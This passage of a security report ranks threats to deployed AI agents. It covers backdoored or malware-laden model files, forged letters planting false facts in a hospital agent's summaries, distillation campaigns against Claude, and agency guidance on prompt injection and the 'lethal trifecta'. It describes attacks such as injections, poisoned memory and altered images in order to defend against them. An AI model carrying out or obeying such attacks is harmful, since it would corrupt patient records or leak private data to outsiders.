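The model files are the first concern. No provider filters the training data or monitors for problems on the hospital's behalf, and one bad model affects every patient. Criminals have put malware into model files, and a foothold in a hospital's network is worth money to them. A backdoor in the weights is much less likely than malware but harder to find. The lack of an internet connection doesn't prevent a wrong summary, but it helps a great deal because an altered template can't download a script and a backdoor can't send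 records out.

False information in the record ranks second. The agent's summaries act as memory, even if the hospital says the agent has none. A false statement about an allergy could affect treatment years later and cause an injury that nobody can undo. Few attackers would gain from this, but a patient who wants a particular drug could forge a letter without thinking about the agent. A hospital that gets its model weights directly from a well-known developer and scans the files could reasonably rank false records first.

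Misleading scans are third. The open weights make altered pixels possible, but readable text in a letter is simpler.

The hospital can rule out eavesdropping by outsiders if no staff connect remotely, and malicious extensions if it writes its own tools. It doesn't pay per token, but an agent stuck in a loop could still slow everyone else's work on the same hardware. The hospital should test from outside its network that nobody can reach the model server. Confirming this takes an afternoon and rules out a threat that would otherwise rank near the top, because many people have left such servers open.

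### Copying a model through its answers

A company can send a competitor's model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. This technique, called distillation, is a normal way to make a small model from a large one when the same company owns both, but doing it without permission can amount to copying. The attack requires a valuable model that outsiders can query, so it concerns companies that own models and hardly anyone else. A wholesaler that rents its model, for example, loses nothing if somebody copies it.

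Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of copying its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. A single request could look harmless, but Anthropic could identify the campaigns because coordinated accounts sent the same narrow kind of request tens of thousands of times. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

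Anthropic's later counts are much higher. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba from May to July. Growth alone could explain the difference only if the campaign ran for about six weeks at its peak rate of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic may also have traced more accounts to Alibaba after June.

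Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, and outsiders can't check the account data behind its attributions. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a US advisory from September, supports Anthropic's account and names six companies, including the three from February. But it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had copied by mid-2025, although they weren't released until August and September of that year. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejects the US accusations as having no basis in fact or law.

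These campaigns can still harm ordinary customers. Copiers often reach Claude through resellers that use stolen API keys, so a firm whose key is stolen may be paying for part of a campaign. Anthropic also reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. DeepSeek chose requests from users of coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode. Some of the forwarded requests contained working passwords and internal company documents that the customers had not meant to send to Anthropic.

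The NSA, CISA and FBI address their advice only to AI companies, recommending that they detect suspicious use, share information about it, and subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers. An honest customer whose heavy, repetitive use resembles copying could also receive altered answers.

### What industry and government guidance recommends

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a June 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, starts from the point that browsing agents, coding agents and assistants connected to other services need different controls. The controls available also depend on who is applying them. A model developer can train the model to resist injections. The firm that deploys it usually can't, but it can limit the agent's access to files, the network and tools.

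The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining controls that make attacks less likely to succeed, such as trained resistance and attack detectors, with fixed limits that text in the model's context can't override. The fixed limits largely determine how much damage an attack can do. An injection that achieves little in a sandbox with few tools could leak data from an agent with access to files and stored passwords.

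For data theft, the brief tests for what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. One proposal is to never give an agent all three at once. The coding agent and the personal assistant have all three. So does the customer-service bot, because the stranger who writes the untrusted message also receives the reply. The hospital's agent cannot send data out.

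Removing one of the three is a good way to prevent data theft, but it doesn't prevent other harms. The hospital's agent can still write a dangerous summary, and a payment can be misdirected without any private data leaking. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that such restrictions make agents less useful. For example, an assistant that can write only to approved addresses can't answer a new customer.

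Six national cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on agentic AI on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies. The full text, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), groups the risks under privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. An agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce, according to a passage of the guidance quoted in GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems*.

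Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that the agencies want organisations to fit agents into their existing security model and not give agents broad access to sensitive data. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) summarises the approach as deploying agents in stages and limiting them to low-risk tasks. This is stricter than ranking threats and dealing with the worst. On this advice, the wholesaler would let its agent check invoices for some time before letting it schedule payments, and the hospital might start with tasks that don't involve patient records.

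The agencies also consider whether anyone can undo the harm. TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises* quotes their recommendation to plan for unexpected behaviour by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) followed up with advice on monitoring agents, logging their actions and having a way to stop them.

The US standards body NIST was still gathering views on agent security in March 2026, when Anthropic answered its request for comments. The Frontier Model Forum considers NIST's existing frameworks, including the Cybersecurity Framework and the SP 800-53 catalogue of controls, relevant to the infrastructure around an agent. But it notes that the Cybersecurity Framework, first released in 2014, wasn't designed for what agents can now do. A hospital can use these frameworks to control access to its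 model server, but not to determine whether a summary in a patient's record works as memory.

### When the vendor changes the product

An assessment based on features can suddenly go out of date if a vendor switches on memory or adds a connector to the customer's email, and the firm may not hear about the change. If Anthropic is right, Moonshot's customers didn't know which model was answering them. ServiceNow's agents could find and call one another by default, which an administrator could easily have missed.

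Writing down why each threat was crossed off lets the firm check later whether the reason still holds. Suppose a shop crossed off false memories "because every chat starts afresh". After each product update, and also once a month, someone can tell the bot a harmless made-up fact, open a new chat and ask about it. If the bot repeats the fact, false memories go back on the list. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the bot keeps no memories, because some agents retrieve a memory only when the topic is close enough.

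Limits that the firm enforces outside the vendor's product are more durable than limits set inside it. If the office network allows the agent to contact only three addresses, a new connector to a fourth service won't work until somebody approves it. If a firm can't find out which features its vendor has switched on, it can rank the threats that depend on those features low, but it shouldn't rule them out.

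### Checklists and thin evidence

A cautious security officer might prefer to work through a full checklist, because a firm can misjudge which threats are likely. Some evidence supports this view. Ling, Yu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 247 papers in *Toward Secure LLM Agents* and found that existing benchmarks don't adequately cover risks that develop over long tasks, depend on stored state or vary with the deployment. These include several of the threats a firm would be trying to rank. The field is also young, with 3 of the papers from 2023 and 121 from 2025, so a ranking made this year may be out of date next year.

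But the first question doesn't depend on attack data. The shop can find out today whether its bot accepts images. Estimating likelihood does involve guesswork, but a low estimate never removes a threat from the list. Where the evidence is very thin, the firm can rank threats mainly by how bad the result would be and whether anyone could undo it.

Checklists also omit some threats. A firm could address all ten items on OWASP's list for agents without considering inflated bills or eavesdropping. Checklists can also include threats that don't apply, and staff who spend a week on image attacks against a text-only bot have less time to secure the agent that issues refunds.

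A checklist is most useful for making sure that nobody forgets to ask about a feature. A firm can quickly go through the whole list to see which threats' preconditions its deployment meets, then spend most of its time on those threats. A hospital may have to document every item for its regulator, but it still has to decide what to fix first.
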